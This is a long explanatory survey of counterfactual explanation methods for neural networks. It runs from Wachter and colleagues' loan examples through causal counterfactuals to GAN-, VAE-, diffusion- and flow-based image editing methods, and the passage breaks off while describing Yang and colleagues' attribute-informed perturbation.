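# Counterfactual explanations of deep neural networks: four approaches from 2019 to 2021 and what became of them

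## What is a counterfactual explanation of a neural network?

A counterfactual explanation of a neural network is a changed version of an input that gets a different prediction from the network. A person can compare the two inputs to see what the original prediction depended on. The technique belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that exists because it is hard to understand deep neural networks by inspecting their internals. Such a network is a long chain of simple numerical operations, and its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output varies with the input, without examining the weights.

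*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) uses the standard example of a refused loan. A bank turns down Alice's mortgage application, largely because of the output of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) whose inputs are her income, credit score, education and age. Alice wants to know why she was refused and what to do differently next time. "Your credit score was too low" answers only the first question. A counterfactual explanation gives her advice for next time by describing a change that would have put her in the approved class, such as an income $10,000 higher or perhaps a new master's degree.

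Answers like "credit score" come from feature-importance methods, which score each input feature by its influence on the decision. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes LIME, one of the most cited of these methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs each through the model, and fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the importance scores. Alice can learn from them that her credit score counted heavily against her, but not how far it would have to rise to change the decision.

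Alice's application is the query, the input whose prediction needs explaining, and the bank's model is the target classifier. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another, and it lies somewhere between her application and an approved one. LIME and most methods for finding counterfactuals are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after training has finished.

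### Searching for the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea the form that later work builds on. Their interest was partly legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had set off a dispute over whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and companies had reasons not to disclose how their models work. Wachter and colleagues proposed statements that don't require this disclosure, such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." An applicant can use such a statement to understand the decision, contest it, or plan the next application.

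To compute such statements, they turned training around. Training a network means holding the examples fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input x′ instead, so as to minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query, f(x′) is the classifier's output for the changed input, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to distance. They solve the problem for one value of λ, raise λ and solve again, stopping when the output is close enough to y′. They also start each run from different random values, because the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

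Suppose a bank's classifier approves an application when 2 × income + savings is at least 4, with both quantities in some convenient unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1 scores 3, which is 1 below the threshold. Feature importance for this classifier is the pair of weights, 2 for income and 1 for savings. The nearest approved point in straight-line distance is an income of 1.4 with savings of 1.2, about 0.45 away. The applicant could also reach the threshold by raising income alone to 1.5 or savings alone to 2.

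If d is squared straight-line distance and the target score is 4, the best x′ at λ = 1 is (1.33, 1.17), which scores 3.83 and is still a refusal. At λ = 10 the best x′ scores 3.98. As λ grows, the solution approaches the nearest point, (1.4, 1.2), but it stops slightly short for any finite λ. An implementation therefore has to aim slightly past the boundary or accept a result just short of it.

Which point is nearest depends on d. Under the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature, (1.4, 1.2) is 0.6 away, while the point that changes only income is nearer, at 0.5. Wachter and colleagues recommend this distance because it tends to leave most features unchanged. They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data, so that features on different scales become comparable.

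The choice of distance can change the explanation substantially. One experiment used a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. It tried several distances when searching for the changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. Under plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade-point average, which has a narrow range, and one student's average went from 3.7 to −1.6. Under the weighted Manhattan distance, the same student's average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

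For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactual raised the exam score and changed race to white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because any one counterfactual captures only some of the facts the decision depends on.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

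Researchers mostly compare methods on four measures. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) used all four in *CEL* to benchmark 14 methods on 18 datasets. Validity is the share of generated counterfactuals that get the desired prediction. Proximity is the distance between the query and the counterfactual, and lower is better. Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the two, so lower is also better; some papers divide it by the total number of features. Plausibility is how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. Furman and colleagues estimate it with a separate model that learns from the data how common different combinations of features are.

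Validity and proximity often conflict. *CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021) covers the two extremes: if only proximity mattered, the best counterfactual would be the query itself, at distance zero, and if only validity mattered, any remote point deep inside the other class would do. Useful counterfactuals lie just across the boundary, where a small error in locating it can turn an approval back into a refusal. In the toy bank, (1.33, 1.17) is closer to the applicant than (1.4, 1.2), but it is useless as advice because the bank would still refuse the loan.

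Published averages can mislead for the same reason. *FlowCF* (2026) defines validity over every query, but averages proximity and sparsity over only the successful counterfactuals. A method that succeeds only with applicants who were nearly approved can therefore get an excellent proximity score.

Plausibility became a concern because the nearest point across the boundary may not resemble anything real. The extreme case is the adversarial example, an input altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues noticed that the standard computation for finding one, the smallest change to an image that flips its label, is "a counterfactual by a different name". For a photograph, this tends to produce small changes spread over many pixels, which a person can barely see. Such a change may be faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what the model computes,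 and still explain nothing to anyone. Wachter and colleagues suggested informally that these images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and they thought counterfactuals could not reliably explain decisions about pictures until researchers could characterise that space better.

Later formulations add terms to the objective. Verma and colleagues penalize the number of changed features and the distance from the training data. They also restrict the search to features a person can act on, so that an explanation doesn't suggest becoming ten years younger. A counterfactual that stays close to real data often requires a larger change to the input than the nearest point across the decision boundary.

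In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, no method was best on every measure. Among the methods that explain one input at a time, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, though in regions where real data are thinner. DiCE changed the fewest features, also with middling plausibility. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both model the data distribution, were nearly perfect on validity and strong on plausibility, but their counterfactuals were not the closest. The measures can't replace human judgement, since Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, found only weak correlations between computed measures and people's ratings.

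Methods also differ in speed. Wachter and colleagues' method uses per-query optimisation, which solves a new search problem for every input that needs explaining. In amortised generation, developers instead train one network in advance to output a counterfactual for any query in a single pass.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

So far, "counterfactual" has meant a nearby input that gets a different prediction. The word has another meaning in the study of causation, and that meaning changes the result of the loan example.

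Suppose that income causes savings according to the rule savings = 1.5 × income − 0.5, which the applicant at (1, 1) fits exactly. Raising income to about 1.29 is then enough, because savings rise to about 1.43 and the score reaches 4. An applicant who followed the nearest counterfactual, (1.4, 1.2), exactly would raise income to 1.4, find savings at 1.6, and then have to spend some of them to get down to 1.2. A search for the nearest point would not return (1.29, 1.43), because its straight-line distance from the start is about 0.52, farther than (1.4, 1.2), even though it requires a smaller raise.

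Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a more realistic example. A loan applicant has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the extra $10,000 adds $3,000 to the balance. A counterfactual can also recommend a change that doesn't work. A team of rice growers might follow one that recommends higher ground, but the higher ground is colder and the predicted yield is no better. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the features a person changes don't affect any others.

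The tool for this kind of reasoning is a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on noise, which represents everything the model leaves out. Each equation is a mechanism that one can change without altering the others. An intervention replaces one equation, for instance by fixing income at a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it.

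The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined counterfactuals in such a model through three steps, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) lists by their usual names. For example, we can ask what would have happened to a second applicant, who has an income of 1 but savings of only 0.6, if their income had been 1.4.

1. Abduction: infer the noise. The rule predicts savings of 1 at this income, so the applicant's personal noise term is −0.4.
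2. Action: intervene. Replace the equation for income with the fixed value 1.4 and leave the equation for savings alone.
3. Prediction: recompute. Savings become 1.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.2, the score is 4, and the bank approves.

Keeping the noise from the abduction step is what ties the answer to this particular person rather than to people in general.

The second applicant has arrived at (1.4, 1.2), the first applicant's nearest counterfactual. So that point, offered as an explanation to the first applicant, describes someone with a higher income and a weaker habit of saving. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the term "backtracking" for counterfactuals that keep the causal laws intact and let the background conditions differ, as opposed to "interventional" counterfactuals. A backtracking question can have more than one answer. In their small numerical model, Pearl's procedure gives a downstream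 variable the value 3, while backtracking allows 3, 3.5 or 4, depending on which background conditions one changes. They consider the two kinds of counterfactual suited to different tasks, and psychologists have found that people use both.

Computing a causal counterfactual requires knowing the equations of the causal model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that the answers depend strongly on the specifics of the model, including how noise enters it. The true model is seldom available, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that a wrong one can lead to advice that does not work. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models because they thought accurate ones were too difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience, and unnecessary for some of their purposes, such as checking a file for mistakes.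 If a clerk typed an income of 1 where the payslip read 1.5, correcting the entry changes only income, so a counterfactual that changes only income is exactly right.

The nearest counterfactual is a claim that the classifier outputs "approve" for the input (1.4, 1.2), regardless of how income and savings are related. It is therefore a mistake to treat it as a poor estimate of the causal counterfactual. It can mislead people when they read it as a claim about what will follow from an action in the world.

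Guo and colleagues state in a footnote that work on counterfactual explanations, including their own, is unrelated to the counterfactuals of causal inference. Chou and colleagues, by contrast, reviewed the algorithms that work with any model, found that they had no basis in causal theory, and considered this a defect that can produce misleading explanations. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use "counterfactual" in the causal sense. They model image generation as a structural causal model with separate mechanisms for the object's shape, its texture and the background. To produce a counterfactual image, they keep the noise fixed and intervene on a mechanism, for example to show how the same picture would look with another background. This procedure does not require a classifier to change its prediction, so their images are not counterfactual explanations in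 the sense defined at the start.

### Generators and latent spaces

The toy bank has two features, but a photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and nearly every random change to them yields something that is no longer a photograph. A common remedy is to search over the inputs to a generator, a network that produces data such as images or table rows from a short vector of numbers. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. A small step in it changes the whole picture, perhaps by slanting a handwritten digit or thickening its strokes, and some directions correspond to properties people can name. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, mention models of face images in which individual latent variables track hairstyle or emotion.

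A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish real examples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is needed. A basic generator turns vectors into pictures but can't do the reverse, so editing an existing picture requires first finding a vector from which the generator can reproduce it.

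A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an input into a small region of latent space, and a decoder, which serves as the generator and rebuilds the input from a vector drawn at random from that region. Training favours accurate reconstruction and also keeps all the regions close to one shared bell-shaped distribution, so a new vector drawn from that distribution usually decodes into something plausible.

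Four approaches from 2019 to 2021 use these parts differently. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, search a GAN's latent vector or attribute settings for a small edit to an image that changes the classifier's answer. Fan Yang and colleagues, in two 2021 papers, edit text and faces through generative models and train a generator that outputs counterfactual table rows directly. Guo and colleagues train the predictor and the explanation generator together, so the explanation is no longer post-hoc. Sauer and Geiger compose images from independently chosen shapes, textures and backgrounds, and train classifiers on them to change what those classifiers rely on.

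## How can editing a generated picture show what a classifier relies on?

If adding glasses to a photograph of a face changes a classifier's answer, then the original answer depended partly on the absence of glasses. This inference needs edits that a person can recognise and name, and a search over individual pixels rarely produces them. Liu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, searched over the controls of a generator instead. They had scientific uses in mind, such as helping a materials researcher use a network that predicts a material's properties to find out which experimental settings to change. An earlier method had replaced square patches of the query image with patches from an image of another class. Liu and colleagues objected that such patches are often meaningless to people and don't correspond to anything an experimenter could adjust.

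### Searching over attributes

Let I be the query image, C the classifier and c′ the class that the user wants to see instead. The generator G takes the image and a list of attribute settings A′, such as hair colour or glasses, and returns an edited image I(A′). Liu and colleagues look for the settings that solve

minimise ‖I − I(A′)‖₁ subject to C(I(A′)) = c′

The double bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel Manhattan distance between the two images. If nobody has labelled any attributes, the generator's latent vector replaces A′. The search changes attributes, but the distance is measured in pixels, so an attribute that alters a small part of the picture adds much less distance than one that alters all of it.

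No formula solves this problem, because the classifier and the generator are both highly non-linear. Liu and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty and minimise

λ · loss(I(A′), c′) + ‖I − I(A′)‖₁

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to c′. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident of c′, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The objective has the same form as the one Wachter and colleagues used, except that a generator now turns the numbers the search adjusts into the image the classifier receives.

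The search uses ordinary gradient descent, and each step runs both networks forwards and then backwards. The backward pass through the classifier shows how to change each pixel to lower the loss, and the distance term adds a change back towards the original pixels. The backward pass through the generator converts these pixel changes into changes to the attributes. The search then moves A′ a little in that direction and repeats.

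The weight λ controls the size of the edit. Suppose a generator has a single dial, a, that makes a face look older, and that turning it by one unit changes the image by one unit of distance. Suppose also that the classifier's probability of "old" is 1/(1 + e^(−2(a − 1))), so its output switches from "young" to "old" at a = 1. With λ = 1.5, the best setting is a ≈ 1.35, where the probability of "old" is 67%. This is a valid counterfactual, but it changes the face more than necessary. With λ = 0.75, the best setting is a ≈ 0.65, and the classifier still outputs "young". Liu and colleagues suggest finding the smallest edit by bisection or any similar one-dimensional search. Here, bisection next uses the midpoint, λ = 1.125, which gives a ≈ 1.11 and a probability of 56%. Since the output is now "old", the next trial is halfway between 0.75 and 1.125. The trials converge on λ = 1, where the edit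 only just reaches the boundary. Each trial needs a complete run of gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues call an edit to another class a "criticism", which is a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense. A "prototype" is an edit towards a more typical member of the same class, which makes the classifier more confident of its original answer. Setting c′ to the original class is not enough to produce a prototype, because the unedited image already satisfies that constraint at a distance of zero, so they change the loss to reward higher confidence.

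### Digits and faces

The first experiment used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The classifier got 99.10% of the test images right, and the generator was a GAN with a latent vector of only ten numbers. Starting from one image of a 9, Liu and colleagues searched for edits towards other digits and recorded the images along the way. On the paths to 2 and to 6, the 9 first turned into a 0. Edits towards prototypes made untidy digits more regular. On the path from 9 to 7, the distance term made the changes smaller and smoother.

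Liu and colleagues took these paths to indicate which digits the classifier treats as similar. The paths also depend on how the generator arranges digits in its latent space, since a search in small steps has to cross whatever lies between the 9s and the 6s.

The second and better-known experiment used CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as hair colour, baldness and glasses. The target classifier sorted the faces into young and old, with an average accuracy of 90.89%. Liu and colleagues edited the photographs with AttGAN, a generator that redraws a photographed face to match a list of attribute settings while keeping the person recognisable.

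AttGAN's 13 attributes in this experiment included young/old. Liu and colleagues held that attribute at its original value and let the search change only the other 12, to find out what besides apparent age could make the classifier label a face "old". If the search could have changed young/old, the easiest way to get that label would have been to switch it, and AttGAN would have added wrinkles. The result would have shown only that the classifier recognises old faces, which was already known from its accuracy.

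Liu and colleagues showed edited pictures of three women whom the classifier had originally labelled young. All three had acquired eyeglasses by the time the classifier's answer changed to "old". Liu and colleagues then counted glasses in the training data and found them much more common among people labelled old. The classifier could therefore have learned to use glasses as a sign of age, and it probably did. But each face changed in several attributes at once, so the edits do not isolate the contribution of the glasses. Glasses also cover few pixels, so the distance term may have favoured them over an equally influential change to the hair.

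Liu and colleagues compared the prototype with the criticism for two men labelled old. The first man's face hardly changed when edited towards the prototype and changed considerably when edited towards "young". The second man's face did the opposite. They concluded that the first was a typical "old" face for this classifier and the second an outlier close to the boundary. The attributes that changed most were mainly related to hair.

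The paper calls its results preliminary and reports no quantitative test of the explanations, such as a count of how often glasses appear across a large sample of edited faces. The eyeglasses finding is best understood as a well-motivated hypothesis about one classifier, and the later methods make it possible to test that hypothesis.

### Avoiding the obvious edit

Holding one attribute fixed by hand requires labelled attributes, as do the face edits of Fan Yang and colleagues. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to do the same without labels. They call a counterfactual trivial if it changes what the classifier is supposed to detect, such as the smile for a smile detector. A developer looking for faults in the detector learns little from such a counterfactual.

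DiVE searches the latent space of a VAE whose training encourages each latent number to control a separate property of the picture. It optimises several edits of the same query together. The objective rewards edits that change the classifier's answer and stay close to the query, and it penalises edits that resemble one another. To avoid trivial edits, DiVE uses Fisher information, the average of the squared gradients of the log-probability, to estimate how strongly each latent number affects the classifier's output. The most influential numbers probably control the obvious attribute, so one variant freezes them. Another variant groups the latent numbers that act together and confines each edit to one group.

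Rodríguez and colleagues counted non-trivial explanations using a second network, which they had adapted from a face-recognition model. An edit succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer but not the second network's. For a classifier of young and old faces, 5% of the edits from an earlier GAN-based method passed this test. Plain DiVE reached 44% and the grouped variant 51%. Freezing the most influential numbers without grouping them gave 43%, so that step alone did not help here.

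They also trained a smile detector with a known bias, using photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not, so that it confused smiling with being male. The second network classified 89% of DiVE's edits towards "smiling" as male, against 42% for a detector trained without the bias. The edits revealed the bias but understated its size, since they changed the apparent gender in 22% of cases, while Rodríguez and colleagues estimated the classifier's actual bias at 75%. A developer could use such edits to discover that a classifier relies on a feature, but would need another measurement to find out how strongly.

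### Training the generator with the classifier

An edit can reveal only properties that the generator can reproduce. A GAN trained on photographs of retinas may not reproduce the small lesions that a disease classifier relies on, because nothing in its training requires it to. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, solved this by including the classifier in the generator's training. Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN with several thousand internal "style" numbers, many of which each control one recognisable property.

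An encoder turns a training image into a vector. StylEx appends the classifier's output for that image and converts the result into style numbers, and a generator is trained to rebuild the image from them. The training loss has the usual GAN term, which rewards realistic pictures, and a reconstruction term, which rewards similarity to the original. Lang and colleagues add a third term, which penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs on the rebuilt image and the original. If the generator leaves out a lesion, the classifier's output changes and the penalty rises.

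After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for the style numbers that matter to the classifier. It raises and lowers each one in turn across a set of images and records the average effect on the score of the desired class. It selects the number with the largest effect, removes the images that this change already explains, and repeats the search on the rest. The result is a short list of single changes, which avoids the problem with the AttGAN edits, where several attributes changed together. For a given image, StylEx can show the most effective changes separately or add them one by one until the classifier's answer flips.

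Lang and colleagues tested how often changing at most ten style numbers could flip the classifier's answer, using 1,000 random images for each classifier. For a retinal disease, the changes flipped the answer for 100% of images when the generator was trained with the classifier, and for 0% when it was trained without it, because it then produced only healthy retinas. For healthy and sick leaves, training with the classifier raised the figure from 58% to 91%. It made almost no difference for faces, where the figure for perceived age rose from 93.0% to 93.9%. An ordinary face generator apparently already covers what a face classifier uses, which is reassuring about the earlier experiments on CelebA. Cats and dogs were the hardest to flip, with ten changes working for only 25% of the images and 40 changes for 94%.

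They also ran a user test in two parts. In the first, people saw two animations of the same attribute changing, then had to pick out that attribute from two further animations. With StylEx attributes, they were right 98% of the time for perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93% for cats and dogs and 92% for leaves. With attributes that an earlier technique had selected from a standard StyleGAN2, they were right 85%, 78%, 65% and 91% of the time, in the same order. In the second part, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx attribute but one, all the descriptions had a word in common.

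Every participant used the word "glasses" for the strongest attribute of the perceived-age classifier. Lang and colleagues had used a different classifier, generator and collection of faces from Liu and colleagues, and had not chosen the attributes by hand. Their result supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that networks learn to associate glasses with age, although it can't confirm what Liu and colleagues' own classifier did. Lang and colleagues stress that such an edit shows an effect on the classifier's output and implies nothing about the true label.

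The user test showed that people can recognise and name the attributes, but it did not measure whether they could predict the classifier's behaviour afterwards. The method is also less practical because every new classifier needs a newly trained generator.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Much of the later work on images uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. Their training begins with the opposite operation. After t steps of added noise, a clean image x has become

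z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A network learns to undo one step at a time, so that repeated use turns pure noise into a new picture. To edit an existing picture, one can add a moderate amount of noise, which destroys fine detail but keeps the composition, and then steer the process that removes it.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced this technique to the field with DiME, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. DiME adds 60 steps of noise, out of 200, to the query image, then uses the target classifier's gradients to steer each denoising step. The classifier has learned from clean photographs, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. Others had steered diffusion models with special classifiers trained on noisy images, but that does not solve the problem here, because the explanation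 has to concern the classifier in use.

At every step, DiME therefore produces a clean draft. It takes the current noisy image z_t, removes all the remaining noise to get a picture x_t, and runs the target classifier on that. A loss function combines the classifier's error with a measure of how different the draft looks from the query. The gradient of this loss tells DiME how to change the clean draft, and the remaining task is to translate it into a change of the noisy image. Computing that exactly would mean going backwards through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead treat z_t as if it were x_t with noise freshly added by the formula above. Rearranged, the formula gives x_t = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε)/√α_t. A small change in z_t then changes x_t by 1/√α_t times as much, and so

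gradient at z_t ≈ (1/√α_t) × gradient at x_t

DiME uses this gradient to shift the next denoising step. If the finished picture does not change the classifier's prediction, DiME starts again with more weight on the classification error.

DiME needed the clean drafts to work well. On a small validation set, it changed the classifier's answer for 97.9% of images. Taking gradients directly from the noisy images reduced this to 19.7%, not far above the 8.6% from adding and removing noise without steering. Using the gradient of the original photograph at every step gave 70.0%, and much less realistic pictures.

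On CelebA, DiME's edits were also far more realistic than DiVE's. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by a recognition network. A lower FID means a closer match. For smiles, DiME scored 3.17 and DiVE 29.4. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiVE, with its published settings, had a validity of only 44.6% on smiles. A longer search raised its validity to 92.0% but also raised its FID to 36.8.

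They also questioned a standard measure of sparsity for faces, the average number of attributes that an edit changes. If a classifier has learned to associate smiling with lipstick, a good explanation should change both, but this measure would penalise it for that. Their alternative compares the attributes that change together in the edits with those that occur together in the labels. DiME's advantage over DiVE almost disappeared on that measure (2.30 against 2.36, where lower is better). The alternative's weakness is that it assumes the classifier has fully learned the correlations in its data.

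Producing the clean drafts makes DiME slow. The first takes about 60 denoising steps, the next 59, and so on, so a single explanation requires roughly 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

### Removing the old class and adding the new one

In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group the method of Liu and colleagues with others that search a latent space by gradient descent, and they see two problems with all of these methods. The gradient can become too weak to move the search, especially when there are many classes and the target is far away. The search also tends to stop as soon as it crosses the classifier's boundary, which may not match the true boundary between the classes. An image classified as a 6 may therefore lack the features of a real 6.

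Their alternative uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. Each training step takes a random noise point z₀, a real data point z₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, which together give a position on the straight line between the two points, (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁. The network learns to predict the direction of travel, z₁ − z₀, from that position and t. Following its predictions in small steps turns noise into data, and reversing the steps turns data into noise.

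LeapFactual works in the latent space of an existing generator and gives the flow network one more input, the class that the target classifier predicts. Because the network receives the class separately, the noise end of the path does not need to encode it and keeps only the rest of the image's information, such as the slant and thickness of the handwriting. To turn an 8 into a 6, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the label 8, which removes what makes the image an 8, and then forwards with the label 6. Cao and colleagues call the backward run lifting, the forward run landing, and the two together a leap.

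One full leap replaces the class entirely and usually changes the picture more than necessary. LeapFactual instead takes many partial leaps, each mixing in a little of the new class, and runs the classifier after each one. Once the classifier outputs "6", lifting and landing use the same label and cancel each other out, so the picture stops changing. An optional second phase lands with a slightly larger step than it lifts, which pushes the picture further into the new class. Cao and colleagues call the results reliable counterfactuals.

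LeapFactual was tested on a version of MNIST designed for measuring the shapes of digits. A gradient search through a VAE, which represented the older family of methods, reached the intended class for 82.8% of images, while LeapFactual reached it for 98.7%. LeapFactual also preserved the handwriting better, with an average error in stroke thickness of 8%, compared with 17% for the gradient search. Its optional phase raised the share of images that reached the intended class to 99.1%, and the thickness error to 9%.

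A second experiment used photographs of galaxies. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on 20% of the data, generated counterfactuals from the same images, and added them to the training set under their new labels. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered the accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. Training on the full set of real photographs gave 85.3%. This is good evidence that the extra phase produces better examples of the new class. But the phase also moves the picture away from the point where the classifier's prediction changes, and a developer looking for the classifier's mistakes may learn more from an unconvincing image that it classifies as a 6.

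LeapFactual does not compute a gradient through the classifier, so in principle a person could take the classifier's place. Cao and colleagues simulated the person with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, by having it sort faces into smiling and not smiling. Five leaps moved 70.6% of 1,024 faces to the other class, and 20 leaps moved 99.3%. Training the flow network takes a lot of computation when the latent space is large.

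### Image methods in 2026

Recent work has concentrated on making the edits faster and confining them to a smaller area. *FastDiME* (2024) replaced DiME's full denoising with a rough one-step estimate of the clean image. *MaskDiME* (2026) adds masks, computed from the classifier's gradients, that restrict the edit to the parts of the picture that influence the decision. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FiRe* that one-step estimates are too poor to give the classifier a clear image, so they use a newer kind of network that predicts a good clean image in one step. They also keep the noise at one fixed level while refining the edit. FiRe produced 1,000 explanations of a smile classifier in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME.

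*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete recent comparison. Its method uses flow matching in a latent space and, unlike LeapFactual, steers the flow with the classifier's gradient. At each step, it compares the direction of the gradient with the direction of the flow. If they conflict, CLEAR weakens the part of the gradient that opposes the flow and keeps the rest. The sharper the conflict, the more it weakens that part. On the smile task, removing the opposing part entirely cut validity from 99.6% to 95.6%, and leaving it untouched doubled the FID. CLEAR also copies every pixel outside the edited region from the original photograph.

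The table gives part of their comparison, covering smiles on a high-resolution version of CelebA and changes between sorrel horses and zebras on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It includes two more diffusion methods, ACE and RCSB. ACE starts from an adversarial example and uses a diffusion model to turn the invisible perturbation into a visible change, while RCSB edits only selected regions.

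| Method | Year | Smile: FID | Smile: validity | Horse/zebra: FID | Horse/zebra: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 2021 | 107.0 | not given | not given | not given |
| DiME | 2022 | 18.1 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| ACE | 2023 | 3.21 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 2025 | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2026 | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 2026 | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

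By these measures, changing a smile is nearly a solved problem. DiME did very well on small pictures of faces but failed on every horse and zebra, and RCSB still makes the most realistic horses and zebras. CLEAR's main advantage is speed, since it ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME on the smile task. But FID doesn't measure whether an edit identifies what the classifier relies on. CLEAR's masks also allow edits only around the 5% of pixels that a separate saliency method ranks highest for smiles, so CLEAR can't reveal that the classifier relies on anything that method misses.

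Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) return to named attributes in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. They build the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of human-readable concepts, which a user can switch on and off while the model generates the picture. This is convenient in the same way as the AttGAN edits, but the classifier it explains is part of the generator.

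*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) generates explanations without noise or a latent space. It pairs similar-looking training images from different classes, such as a thin 4 and a thin 5, and trains one flow network to turn the first directly into the second. An additional loss term rewards pictures that the target classifier assigns to the new class. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, CounterFlow reached the intended class every time, while FastDiME reached it 16% of the time and used about 900 times as much computation per picture. The comparison covers only images of up to 32 by 32 pixels.

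CounterFlow's intermediate pictures are relevant to interpreting any of these edits. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the classifier's answer changed early on the path, and the remaining steps made the picture a more convincing example of the new class. Someone who compares only the first and last pictures will see many differences that were not necessary to change the classifier's answer.

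## How did Yang and colleagues generate counterfactuals for text, faces and tables?

"Yang et al. (2021)" can refer to either of two papers, both with Fan Yang of Texas A&M University as first author. In *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) edit short reviews and photographs of faces by searching through a generative model, much as Liu and colleagues did with pictures in 2019. In *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation*, Yang, Alva and colleagues (2021) train a generator that outputs counterfactual table rows without a search. Rodríguez and colleagues cite the first paper and Guo and colleagues cite the second, but neither group tested the method it cited.

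### Searching over features and attributes together

Gradient descent works by small changes, so it can adjust the brightness of a pixel but can't gradually turn the word "worst" into "best". Attribute-Informed Perturbation (AIP), the first paper's method, therefore searches over an encoded version of the query, which it can adjust gradually whether the query is a review or a photograph.

An encoder turns the query into two lists of numbers. The list z holds unnamed features, and the list a holds labelled attributes, such as the sentiment of a review or the presence of glasses. A decoder turns the two lists back into a sentence or a picture. During training, one loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the original, and another uses a separate classifier to check that the output has the attributes in a.

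With the encoder and decoder fixed, AIP looks for the z and a that minimise

cross-entropy(F(G(z, a)), y\*) + α · (‖z − z₀‖ + ‖a − a₀‖)

Here G is the decoder, F the target classifier, y\* the desired class, and z₀ and a₀ the encoding of the query. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Liu and colleagues adjusted either the attributes or the latent vector, while AIP adjusts both. AIP also measures distance between encodings instead of between pixels, so it doesn't inherently favor changing attributes that cover a small part of the picture, such as glasses.

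Each step moves z and a against the gradient of this loss:

z ← z − μ · (gradient with respect to z)
a ← a − γ · (gradient with respect to a)

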